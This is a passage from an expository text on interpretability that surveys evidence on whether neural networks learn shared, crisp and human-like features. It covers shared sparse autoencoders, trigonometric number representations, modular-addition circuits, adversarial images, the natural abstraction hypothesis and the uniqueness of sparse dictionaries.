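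Pairing entries from separate dictionaries is difficult, because two autoencoders fitted to the same network already disagree on many of them. A more direct approach is to train one dictionary for several networks. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share one list of features. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes a batch of images, and every decoder tries to reconstruct its own model's activations from that code:

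$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left\|A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\right\|_F.$$

Here $Z^{(i)}$ is the code from the chosen model $i$, and $A^{(j)}$ and $D^{(j)}$ are the activations and dictionary directions of model $j$.

The shared features ranged from colours and curves to animal parts and crowds of faces. Features that all three models used tended to matter more for reconstructing the activations. DINOv2 had more features of its own than the other two did.

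This doesn't show that the models would have matched without the joint training, which directly rewards a match. The result can also be misleading, as in the example of the four coloured shapes. Networks A and E have only one of their two units in common, but a shared dictionary with one entry per object can reconstruct both exactly. Both encoders can pick the right entry for every object, so all four dictionary entries match.

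*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the match remains when each model is encoded without the others. The researchers trained one dictionary on versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. Because the models split text into different tokens, the comparison used only positions where all four had processed exactly the same text. In half of the training steps, the four models jointly determined which 128 dictionary entries were active. In the rest, one randomly selected model determined the entries for all four, which prepared each encoder to select entries without the others.

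When entries were later selected separately for each model, the same entry filled an average of 59 of the 128 places (46%) in all four. A typical entry's activation strength had a correlation of 0.785 across models, 1.8 times the figure for separately trained autoencoders whose entries the researchers paired afterwards. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for separate ones, so sharing reduced accuracy only slightly.

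Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly encourages the models to activate the same dictionary entries to similar degrees. As a partial check, they froze the dictionary and attached models that had not been used to create it. One was Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention. Working alone, it reached 97% of the variance explained by its dedicated autoencoder.

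Such a model cannot have influenced the dictionary, so the result is evidence that the shared features are useful beyond the original four models. But the new encoder still learns from the entries that the original models select. In tests that held out one of the four models, the overlap was 66 of 128, higher than with joint training, perhaps because the new encoder had learned to imitate the others. Attaching a network with random weights would show how much overlap this training can produce on its own.

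The match between models is closer for what activates an entry than for what the entry does. Ognev and colleagues wrote one description for each shared entry and scored it separately in every model. Clarity scores, which measure how well the description separates text that activates the entry from text that doesn't, had an average correlation of 0.93 across pairs of models. The correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness scores, which measure whether changing the entry has the described effect on the output. A description that works in one model is therefore likely to identify when the entry is active in another, but is much less reliable about the entry's effect on that model's output.

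## Features that models share and people do not: arithmetic and adversarial images

Each of those shared entries had a human-readable description. Networks also share features that few people would think to look for, and the clearest examples come from arithmetic.

### Numbers on circles

A language model starts by looking up a vector, called an *embedding*, for each token of its input. In many models every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own embedding. One might expect these embeddings to lie along a line from small to large. Models do record size, but they also place numbers on circles. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the coordinates

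$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

so numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by $T$ share a point. The usual periods are 2, 5 and 10. With period 10, one step is 36 degrees and every number ending in 7 sits at 252 degrees. With period 2 there are only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 47 + 38, the angles on the period-10 circle are 252 and 288 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180, or five steps, so the answer ends in 5. The other circles are consistent with this. With period 5, the angles are 144 and 216 degrees, which make a full turn, so the answer is a multiple of five. With period 2, they are 180 and 0, so the answer is odd. A circle with period 100 would supply the tens digit. Its steps are only 3.6 degrees, and 169.2 plus 136.8 gives 306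 degrees, or 85 steps. On its own, this circle would have to be accurate to within 1.8 degrees to give the exact answer, while the period-10 circle tolerates errors of up to 18 degrees.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized language models add in this way. They represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a straight direction for size. The models could also add with the straight direction alone, but preliminary results from one of them, GPT-J, suggest this would be much less accurate because the direction is noisy.

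### Spikes without readable remainders

Researchers usually look for circles with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each possible period as one counts from 0 to 999. A circle with period 10 produces a spike at that period. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, several non-transformer language models and two older sets of word embeddings. They found the same spikes without using a model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because writers favour round numbers.

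A shared spike is therefore weak evidence of shared arithmetic. As a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. The table compares systems based on the same 10 billion tokens of text. Gated DeltaNet is a recent recurrent network, and the LSTM is a much older recurrent design.

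| System | Spike at period 10 | κ at period 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 78 |
| word2vec (word embeddings) | Yes | 29 |
| LSTM | Yes, larger than the Transformer's | About 0 |
| Number frequencies alone | Yes | About 0 |

At period 10, a κ of 85 means the probe classifies the last digit correctly for about 87% of numbers. The LSTM has the larger spike, but a probe cannot decode anything from it.

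Fu and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem. If numbers are grouped by their remainder when divided by $T$, the total Fourier power at period $T$ and its harmonics is exactly $N$ times the variance of the groups' average embeddings, where $N$ is the number of embeddings. A spike therefore depends only on these averages. A probe's accuracy also depends on how far individual embeddings are from their group's average, because the probe has to classify each number.

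A one-dimensional embedding of the kind used in the proof makes this concrete. Let

$$e(n) = (n \bmod 10) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where the second term counts the complete tens in $n$. If $B = 0.001$, every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.1, and a linear probe reads the last digit perfectly. If $B = 2$, the numbers 39, 47, 55, 63 and 71 all land on 15, and no linear probe can be right more than about 11% of the time. The averages for the ten digits are equally far apart in both cases, so the power at period 10 is identical. Even in the second case it is about 25 times the power at neighbouring frequencies, which is a clear spike. (The proof itself uses a larger $B$, for which the power is just as large but hardly stands out from its neighbours.)

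The theorem also includes the converse, that no linear probe can beat guessing without power at period $T$, which is slightly too strong. For $T = 2$, if 0, 2 and 4 are embedded at −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 at 1, 1 and −2, then even and odd numbers both average zero, but a cut at zero still classifies four of the six correctly. The claim does hold for the paper's probes, because they are logistic regressions, which give the embedding zero weight when equally large classes have equal averages.

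Two networks can have closely matching spectra while sharing none of the features that a linear map can extract.

### What makes the remainders readable

To find out what the Transformer learns beyond the spikes, Fu and colleagues retrained it on altered text. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, the spikes remained but κ fell to chance. When they instead replaced each document's numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, which breaks the link between a number and the words around it, κ at period 10 fell from 85 to 29. Shortening the context also lowered κ, to 41 when each token could attend only to the one before it and to 72 with windows of 64 tokens. The model evidently learns remainders from both the words and the other numbers that appear near a number.

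Architecture also matters. Giving the LSTM residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total, raised its κ at period 10 from chance to 39.

The Transformer's scores at different periods bear on whether these features are human-like. Its κ was 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10, but only 64 at period 5. The last digit determines the remainder on division by five, so converting the period-10 probe's answers would give a κ of about 84 at period 5. But a linear probe for period 5 has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 into a single region, whereas a probe for period 10 can give them separate ones. The lower score suggests that the two groups do not lie close together. If so, the information a probe can use is organised mainly by last digit and by odd and even, both of which have everyday names. Periods with no connection to ten, such as 3, 7 and 9, stayed near chance.

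The periods seem to come from the way people write numbers. Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers only on addition. When numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into blocks of three, every output token was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry, and all runs developed readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10. When each number fitted into one token, the embeddings differed between random seeds and optimizers, and κ stayed near chance. Six-digit addition produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but none in base 16. The main comparison used only two seeds per optimizer, but the difference was large. Networks share these features because they share a notation and a way of splitting it up, either of which could have been different.

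### How universal the number features are

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, make the stronger claim that number representations are almost perfectly universal. They compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each pair of models, they checked whether the similarities between number embeddings in one matched those in the other. Numbers matched better than random word pieces in every pair, although some Phi models matched the rest less well.

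They also report that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff at which agreement was still perfect, so the figure is less striking than it sounds. A more useful result is that the models agreed less on random word pieces at the same cutoff. But how often each number appears in text is enough to produce the main spikes, so models trained on similar text could agree on their strongest frequencies without having learned any arithmetic.

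The evidence from inside the models is better. Štefánik and colleagues designed a probe that fits sine waves to the activations, and trained it on numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as cooking and medicine. In six models, its accuracy on numbers it had not been trained on was over 80% at most layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, apart from the first and last.

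This probe found information that a general-purpose tool missed. Models split a long number into several tokens, and the researchers tested how much of the whole number they could recover from the activations at its last token. TunedLens, a tool that translates activations into predicted tokens, recovered earlier tokens only up to two positions back and with about 50% accuracy. The sine-wave probe recovered the token immediately before the last with 99% accuracy. Someone who assumed that models store numbers like other words would have concluded that most of this information was absent.

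Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a model uses these patterns by taking problems it got wrong and moving its activations towards the pattern for the correct answer. Depending on the layer, this fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division, so later layers can use the pattern. They also conclude that imprecise waves cause the errors, but the result supports this less strongly because the intervention supplied the right answer along with a cleaner pattern.

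### Is a feature human-like if nobody adds with it?

People can name the properties that the circles represent. A child could say that a number is even or ends in 7. A mathematician can name the circle too, and anyone who can read a clock could learn to add angles.

Single directions are harder to recognise. The cosine direction of the period-10 circle is most active for numbers ending in 0, so a person who saw only the strongest examples would call it "round numbers". But it is 81% as active for 31 and 39 as for 30, and as strongly negative for 35 as it is positive for 30. The description is right about the extremes but wrong in the middle of the range, as human guesses about image units often are. The circle also fits human judgements of similarity poorly, because it puts 7 and 997 in the same position.

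Kantamneni and Tegmark defend the comparison with people by arguing that decimal notation is itself periodic, with one digit repeating every 10 numbers, another every 100, and so on, and that people add with digits because this is more accurate than measuring lengths on a slide rule. This is a good argument that the feature is human-like, but not that the procedure is. People add 7 and 8 by recalling the answer or counting on, not by multiplying cosines. A naming test would detect the shared feature but would not show how the model uses it.

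### Addition with 113 hours on the clock

The procedure is easier to study in a small network that does nothing else. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a + b$ modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to become accurate on the rest. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

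By then the network had learned a short calculation. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of $wa$ and $wb$. The middle of the network combines them with school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The final weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise would rank it above the correct one. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that comes close on one circle is usually far off on the others.

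This network is very crisp by the standards of real networks. Most neurons respond to a single frequency, and ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, account for almost all of the weights that turn neurons into answers. The network also uses these features causally, since removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. A sine or cosine is of little use alone, so the natural unit is the circle they form together, which is one of the multi-dimensional features that Engels and colleagues describe.

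The circles are less familiar than an ordinary clock because their numbers are in a scrambled order. At frequency 14, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, because adding 8 moves the angle by 14 × 8 = 112 steps, one short of the 113 in a full turn.

Another training run may well settle on different frequencies, so networks that carry out the same calculation can fail every comparison of representations on the ladder. Suppose one network uses only frequency 1 and another only frequency 2. Over the 113 numbers, the waves of one are uncorrelated with those of the other, so linear CKA between their embeddings is 0. No linear map turns one circle into the other. The networks don't share neighbours either, because 0 is next to 1 in the first and next to 57 in the second. But multiplying every input to the first network by 2 would turn it into the second. If each network uses five equally strong frequencies,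 CKA is the fraction of frequencies they share, which averages about 0.09 for random choices among the 56 possible frequencies.

The same calculation appears in quite different settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a network that had to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. The network was a diffusion model, a type that generates images by removing noise. It too encoded its inputs as periodic features and used trigonometric identities to combine them.

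### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that circles can support two methods. In the *clock* method, the network adds the two angles. This requires multiplying sines and cosines, which a transformer can do with attention, the step that mixes information from different tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens. When the researchers fixed these proportions in advance, the network could only add the embeddings, and it learned the *pizza* method instead.

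The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two positions on the circle. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions, then

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, but almost at the edge. Doubling 15 gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock, which is the correct sum for both pairs.

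The method breaks down for opposite positions. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In general the score for each answer carries an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference modulo 59 by isolating single circles in the network with fixed attention. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer for 33% of pairs and three circles together for 91%, which is consistent with different circles failing on different pairs. With three circles, the network with ordinary attention was right for every pair.

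The networks also differed in how their answers depended on the two inputs. Under the pizza formula, a small change to either embedding should affect an answer's score in the same way, while under the clock formula it generally should not. The measured similarity of the two effects was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention. On this evidence, two crisp networks had learned the same task from the same data by different methods.

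### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both methods are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

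A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use less exact clues. Each neuron is active for a band of neighboring answers on its circle. One band leaves many candidates, but bands on several circles overlap only at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles, or frequencies, needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 59, their bound gives five random frequencies at least a 90% chance of scoring the correct answer more than 0.5 above every other, where the maximum score is 5. When they trained networks on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in both "clocks" and "pizzas".

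Any two networks that solve a task will look the same under an abstract enough description, so it matters whether this description could have been wrong. It would have been wrong for a network that stored a table of answers, or for one whose number of frequencies grew in proportion to the modulus. The pizza formula predicts that one network will perform poorly on 1 and 7 while another won't, but this description is too general to do so.

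A follow-up by largely the same group goes further and denies that the two differ even in their geometry. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the observation that the input to each first-layer neuron is close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, all the neurons with one frequency are mixtures of just two quantities, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. These are the pizza midpoints at twice the size, and they fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons need four quantities, which trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

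In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation for both the supposed clock and the pizza, and both were discs. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and the patterns of shifts were nearly indistinguishable under fixed and ordinary attention. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side learned the torus. Since a disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one shape or a linear projection of it.

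This is strong evidence that the clock network doesn't add angles before its first layer of neurons, as the original account held. It doesn't by itself explain why the two networks treated their inputs so differently in the earlier tests, which measured the output. Whether they agree depends on where one looks:

| What one compares | "Clock" and "pizza" networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
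| Frequencies | Can differ between any two runs |
| Shape of the inputs to the first layer of neurons | The same (a disc) |
| Dependence of the output scores on the gap between the inputs | Strong in the pizza, weaker in the clock |
| Abstract procedure | The same |

Although none of these rows is the one true description, the fourth is the most useful for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, and the last is the most useful for knowing what to look for in a network nobody has examined yet.

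### Image changes that people barely notice

The periodic features are easy to describe once someone has found them, but image classifiers also rely on some features that people may never see. A change that looks like faint noise, or is invisible to people, can make a classifier label a photograph of an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Researchers call such altered pictures *adversarial images*. The same picture often misleads other networks too, including ones with a different architecture that were not used to produce it. This would be hard to explain if each network's mistakes were peculiar to its own training.

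In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial images work by changing faint patterns that models use and people don't, while leaving the visible patterns alone. Photographs contain many of these faint patterns. Models learn them because they help to predict what a photograph shows, and training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy.

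A pattern too faint for people to see can still be enough to tell cats from dogs. Suppose photographs have 10,000 pixels, and the pattern makes each pixel 0.03 units lighter or darker in cats and does the opposite in dogs, while ordinary variation in a pixel has a standard deviation of 1. No single pixel is useful on its own. But a network that adds up all the pixels with the right signs gets a signal of 300 against noise of 100 (if the pixels vary independently), and can tell cats from dogs 99.9% of the time. Changing each pixel by 0.06 reverses the pattern, and the network then gives the wrong answer with equal confidence. Because the pattern is in the photographs, any network trained on them can learn it, so the same change can mislead many networks.

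Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training new networks on altered images, each labelled with the wrong answer its alteration was designed to produce. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs called cats. The new networks still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They could only have learned this from the faint patterns added by the alterations, so those patterns must carry real information about the categories. The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial image works this way, and some may exploit a network's errors instead.

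These features are an image example of the table row in which networks agree without being human-like. In ordinary photographs the visible and faint patterns nearly always occur together, as the triangles and wooden tables did, so a classifier can match human labels while relying heavily on patterns people ignore. The online essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that the difference also appears without any intent to deceive. If an image is optimised to produce the strongest possible "apple" response in the network, it stops looking like an apple to people.

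The gap may depend on how the network is built. The essay describes work by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who trained classifiers on several copies of each image at different resolutions and required consistent classifications across them. This may help because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels out a fine pattern of alternating light and dark but preserves the outline of an elephant. A network that must give the same answer at every scale can't depend on the fine pattern alone.

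The alterations that still misled these classifiers made sense to people. One turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark contour and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, networks learn human-like visual concepts from image data only if the architecture also favours consistency across scales.

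Examples like these are suggestive, but other researchers have disputed how robust the classifiers are, and that dispute also affects the evidence that their features are human-like. The original researchers found the recognisable changes by searching for whatever would alter the network's answer. If a better search finds changes that nobody can see, the network has kept features that people don't use, and the first search missed them. A more direct test would be to take altered images that mislead many standard classifiers and show them to one trained at several resolutions. If its features are closer to human ones, most of those images should not mislead it.

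## Arguments that one property brings the others

Adversarial images and scrambled number circles show that networks can share features that people don't use. Despite such exceptions, crispness, human-likeness and agreement may usually occur together. There are four main arguments that they do, and each depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

### Capability and Olah's curve

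Evan Hubinger (2019) reported the first argument in a forum post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah is an interpretability researcher known for visualising what the units of image networks respond to. The post describes a curve he uses to show how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are messy. Interpretability then rises again until models reach roughly human performance, and falls after that. The argument for the rise has three premises:

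1. Mid-sized networks have confused features because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need.
2. Stronger networks have enough capacity, so their features are crisper.
3. Up to about human performance, the concepts that work best are ones that people also have.

If all three are true, networks become both crisp and human-like as they approach human performance. Past that point, their concepts are, in Hubinger's summary, "still crisp but now quite alien", so on this curve a network can be crisp without being human-like.

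This is easy to miss because the curve has a single vertical axis for interpretability. In the dip, models are hard to interpret because their features are not crisp. At the far right, the features are crisp but unfamiliar. Better tools for separating features might help with the dip, but would do little for the decline at the end, where people would have to learn new concepts. Hubinger suggests this decline might disappear if an "amplified overseer", a person assisted by AI systems, did the interpreting.

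Olah commented under the post that it was a "pretty accurate" description of his views. When another commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would be on the curve, he said he could only speculate without examining it, but that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could understand them with effort, and expected the decline to consist of useful abstractions that take "more and more effort to understand". An "alien" concept in this sense fails the naming test, but people might still be able to learn it.

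Superposition provides a mechanism for the first premise, since a layer with fewer units than useful features has to overlap them. The second premise also requires capacity to grow faster than the number of features worth storing. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and stores 5,000 features, or five per unit. If the same layer in a stronger network has 2,000 units but stores 20,000 features, it has ten per unit and is more crowded. The theory of superposition doesn't determine whether capacity or the number of features grows faster.

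Olah's example is that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, is more interpretable than AlexNet, from 2012. But AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, almost nine times as many as InceptionV1, so "capacity" would have to mean something other than parameter count, such as depth. The two networks also have different designs, which could explain the difference in interpretability even if capability has no effect.

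Later evidence is less favourable. Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the newer models they tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Colin and colleagues likewise found no sign that better task performance brings more recognisable features. One could reply that GoogLeNet was already close to human accuracy at classifying photographs, so the later models would be near the top of the curve. That may be right, but the curve is then hard to test unless someone specifies in advance where it peaks.

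In a review under Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan questioned the evidence for the third premise. He wrote that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but a wide enough search for images that strongly activate a neuron produces bizarre pictures. This suggests that researchers have misunderstood what the neuron represents. He also knew of nobody who had learned anything new about Go by looking inside Go programs. Schut and colleagues' work with chess grandmasters has since produced some knowledge of this kind for chess.

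Filan's other objection applies even if all three premises are true. People have concepts that other people understand easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from a brain's wiring. Similarly, a network could use crisp, familiar concepts in a form that current tools fail to find.

### One world and many learners

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth, starts from the structure of the world instead of the capacity of the network. An abstraction in this sense is a summary that discards most of the detail about a system but keeps what matters for predicting things elsewhere. To predict whether bathwater will scald someone, you need its temperature but not the speed of each molecule. The hypothesis has three parts:

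1. The world abstracts well, so short summaries capture most of what one part of it reveals about distant parts.
2. People's everyday concepts are largely summaries of this kind.
3. Other learners, including neural networks, arrive at the same summaries.

If so, networks should agree with one another, and they should also agree with people.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that bears on the third part. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent may explain the observations with different internal variables, called *latents*. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

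- *Mediation*: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ are both at most $\epsilon$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose two photographs show the same bicycle in unrelated lighting, and an observer already knows everything about the bicycle except its colour. Either photograph reveals the colour, so the colour is redundant. Once the observer knows the colour, the first photograph doesn't help predict the second, so the colour also mediates.

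The theorem guarantees that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. This holds because anything that both parts reveal is information they share, and Bob's mediator has to contain all the shared information. No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent, because each trivially mediates. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either part alone, which is what redundancy requires.

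The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's mediation has error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and the redundancy of Alice's latent has error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the uncertainty about her latent given his is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. The second batch predicts the majority in the first with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

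The guarantee is much weaker when each part carries only a little evidence. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off, and two sensors each report its position correctly 90% of the time. Either sensor alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the switch, so the bound is 0.94 bits. The switch has only one bit of uncertainty to begin with, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. The theorem therefore gives most reason to expect shared concepts for facts that are recorded in many parts of the world, such as the colour of a bicycle.

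Even a strong guarantee barely constrains how Bob represents the concept. He may store the whole first photograph, in which case the colour is a function of his latent but has no variable of its own. The fractured network with one unit for each coloured shape would also satisfy the theorem, because those units determine the colour. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation could be very complicated, and the two representations need not be crisp or have a high similarity score.

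The agents must also divide the world into the same parts. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. It qualifies when the parts are chunks of gas large enough to give a precise estimate of the temperature and far enough apart to be independent given the temperature. It doesn't qualify when the parts are single molecules, because the speed of one molecule is poor evidence about the temperature of the gas. An agent that divided the gas differently might have no reason to form the concept of temperature.

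A third assumption, that the agents make the same predictions, explains how networks can agree on a concept that people lack. In the earlier example, a faint pixel pattern distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. If we ignore the visible animal and divide each photograph into top and bottom halves, either half reveals the pattern's direction about 98% of the time, leaving only 0.07 bits of uncertainty. Given that direction, the two halves are independent.

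So the direction of the pattern is close to a natural latent. Any network that fully predicts how the halves are correlated must have a latent that nearly determines that direction. People don't notice correlations this faint, so they don't make the same predictions and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Networks that learn from the same world can therefore share representations that aren't human-like.

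The second part of the hypothesis, about human concepts, has to be tested mostly by observation. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of likely meanings. This is good evidence that people share ways of dividing up the world. It doesn't show that "chair" or "promise" meets the two conditions, because babies also have similar brains and grow up in human environments, which could explain why they share these concepts.

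The third part has a similar gap. A natural latent contains the least information that any exact mediator can have, so Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to use it. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. A network with spare capacity could keep much more information, and training might reward it for doing so.

### From crisp features to shared features

The third argument starts with crispness and tries to derive agreement:

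1. Each network's activations are sparse sums of separate features.
2. Only one set of features gives sums that sparse, apart from changes in order and scale.
3. If two networks make the same predictions, a linear map turns one network's representation into the other's.

If all three hold exactly, the conclusion follows. Write the first network's activations as $f = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z$ records which features are active. If an invertible matrix $B$ turns these into the second network's activations, then

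$$f' = Bf = (BD)z.$$

The directions change from $D$ to $BD$ but $z$ stays the same, so every input activates the same features in both networks. By the second premise, this is also the only sufficiently sparse description of the second network, so a researcher who finds such a description should have found the shared features.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that the classical condition for a unique sparse description depends on the *spark* of the dictionary $D$. The spark is the smallest number of directions in $D$ that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, equals zero. If at most $m$ features are active at once and the spark is greater than $2m$, each activation vector has only one sparse code. If two different codes $z$ and $z'$ gave the same vector, $D(z - z')$ would be zero. But $z -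 z'$ has at most $2m$ non-zero entries, which is too few for the directions to cancel.

Elhage and colleagues' small network, which stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, shows how restrictive this condition is. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the pentagon has a spark of 3. A single active feature has a unique code, but when two are active, other pairs can produce the same activations.

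Computing the spark is impractical for large dictionaries, so researchers look for conditions that are easier to check. One is low *coherence*, written $\mu$, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Codes are certain to be unique if

$$m < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

In a dictionary of 16,384 entries for a layer of 768 units, the width of the smallest GPT-2, at least one pair of directions must have an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more. The formula then guarantees unique codes for at most 14 active entries, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 autoencoders allow 64. Their codes could still be unique, but the formula can't establish that.

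So far the dictionary has been fixed in advance. For it to be identifiable, the data must also rule out other dictionaries. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) prove in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that data can do this under quite general conditions, even when noisy. Some of the original directions may be recoverable even if the dictionary fails the spark condition or its size is overestimated.

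These results describe the dictionary that gives the sparsest codes, but a sparse autoencoder may not find it. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), computing the best sparse code is difficult even with a known dictionary, and the usual nearly linear encoder is probably too simple to do it. The paper adds that it is unclear whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet the identifiability conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a uniqueness result for TopK autoencoders, but the result requires zero reconstruction error, which the GPT-2 autoencoders don't achieve.

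A unique description could also be wrong. If only one entry may be active at a time, the unique description of network A is the dictionary with one entry per object, even though the network computes with colour and shape. Identifiability theorems can guarantee that a method finds a network's own features only if the network satisfies their assumptions about sparsity.

### Equal predictions and nearly equal predictions

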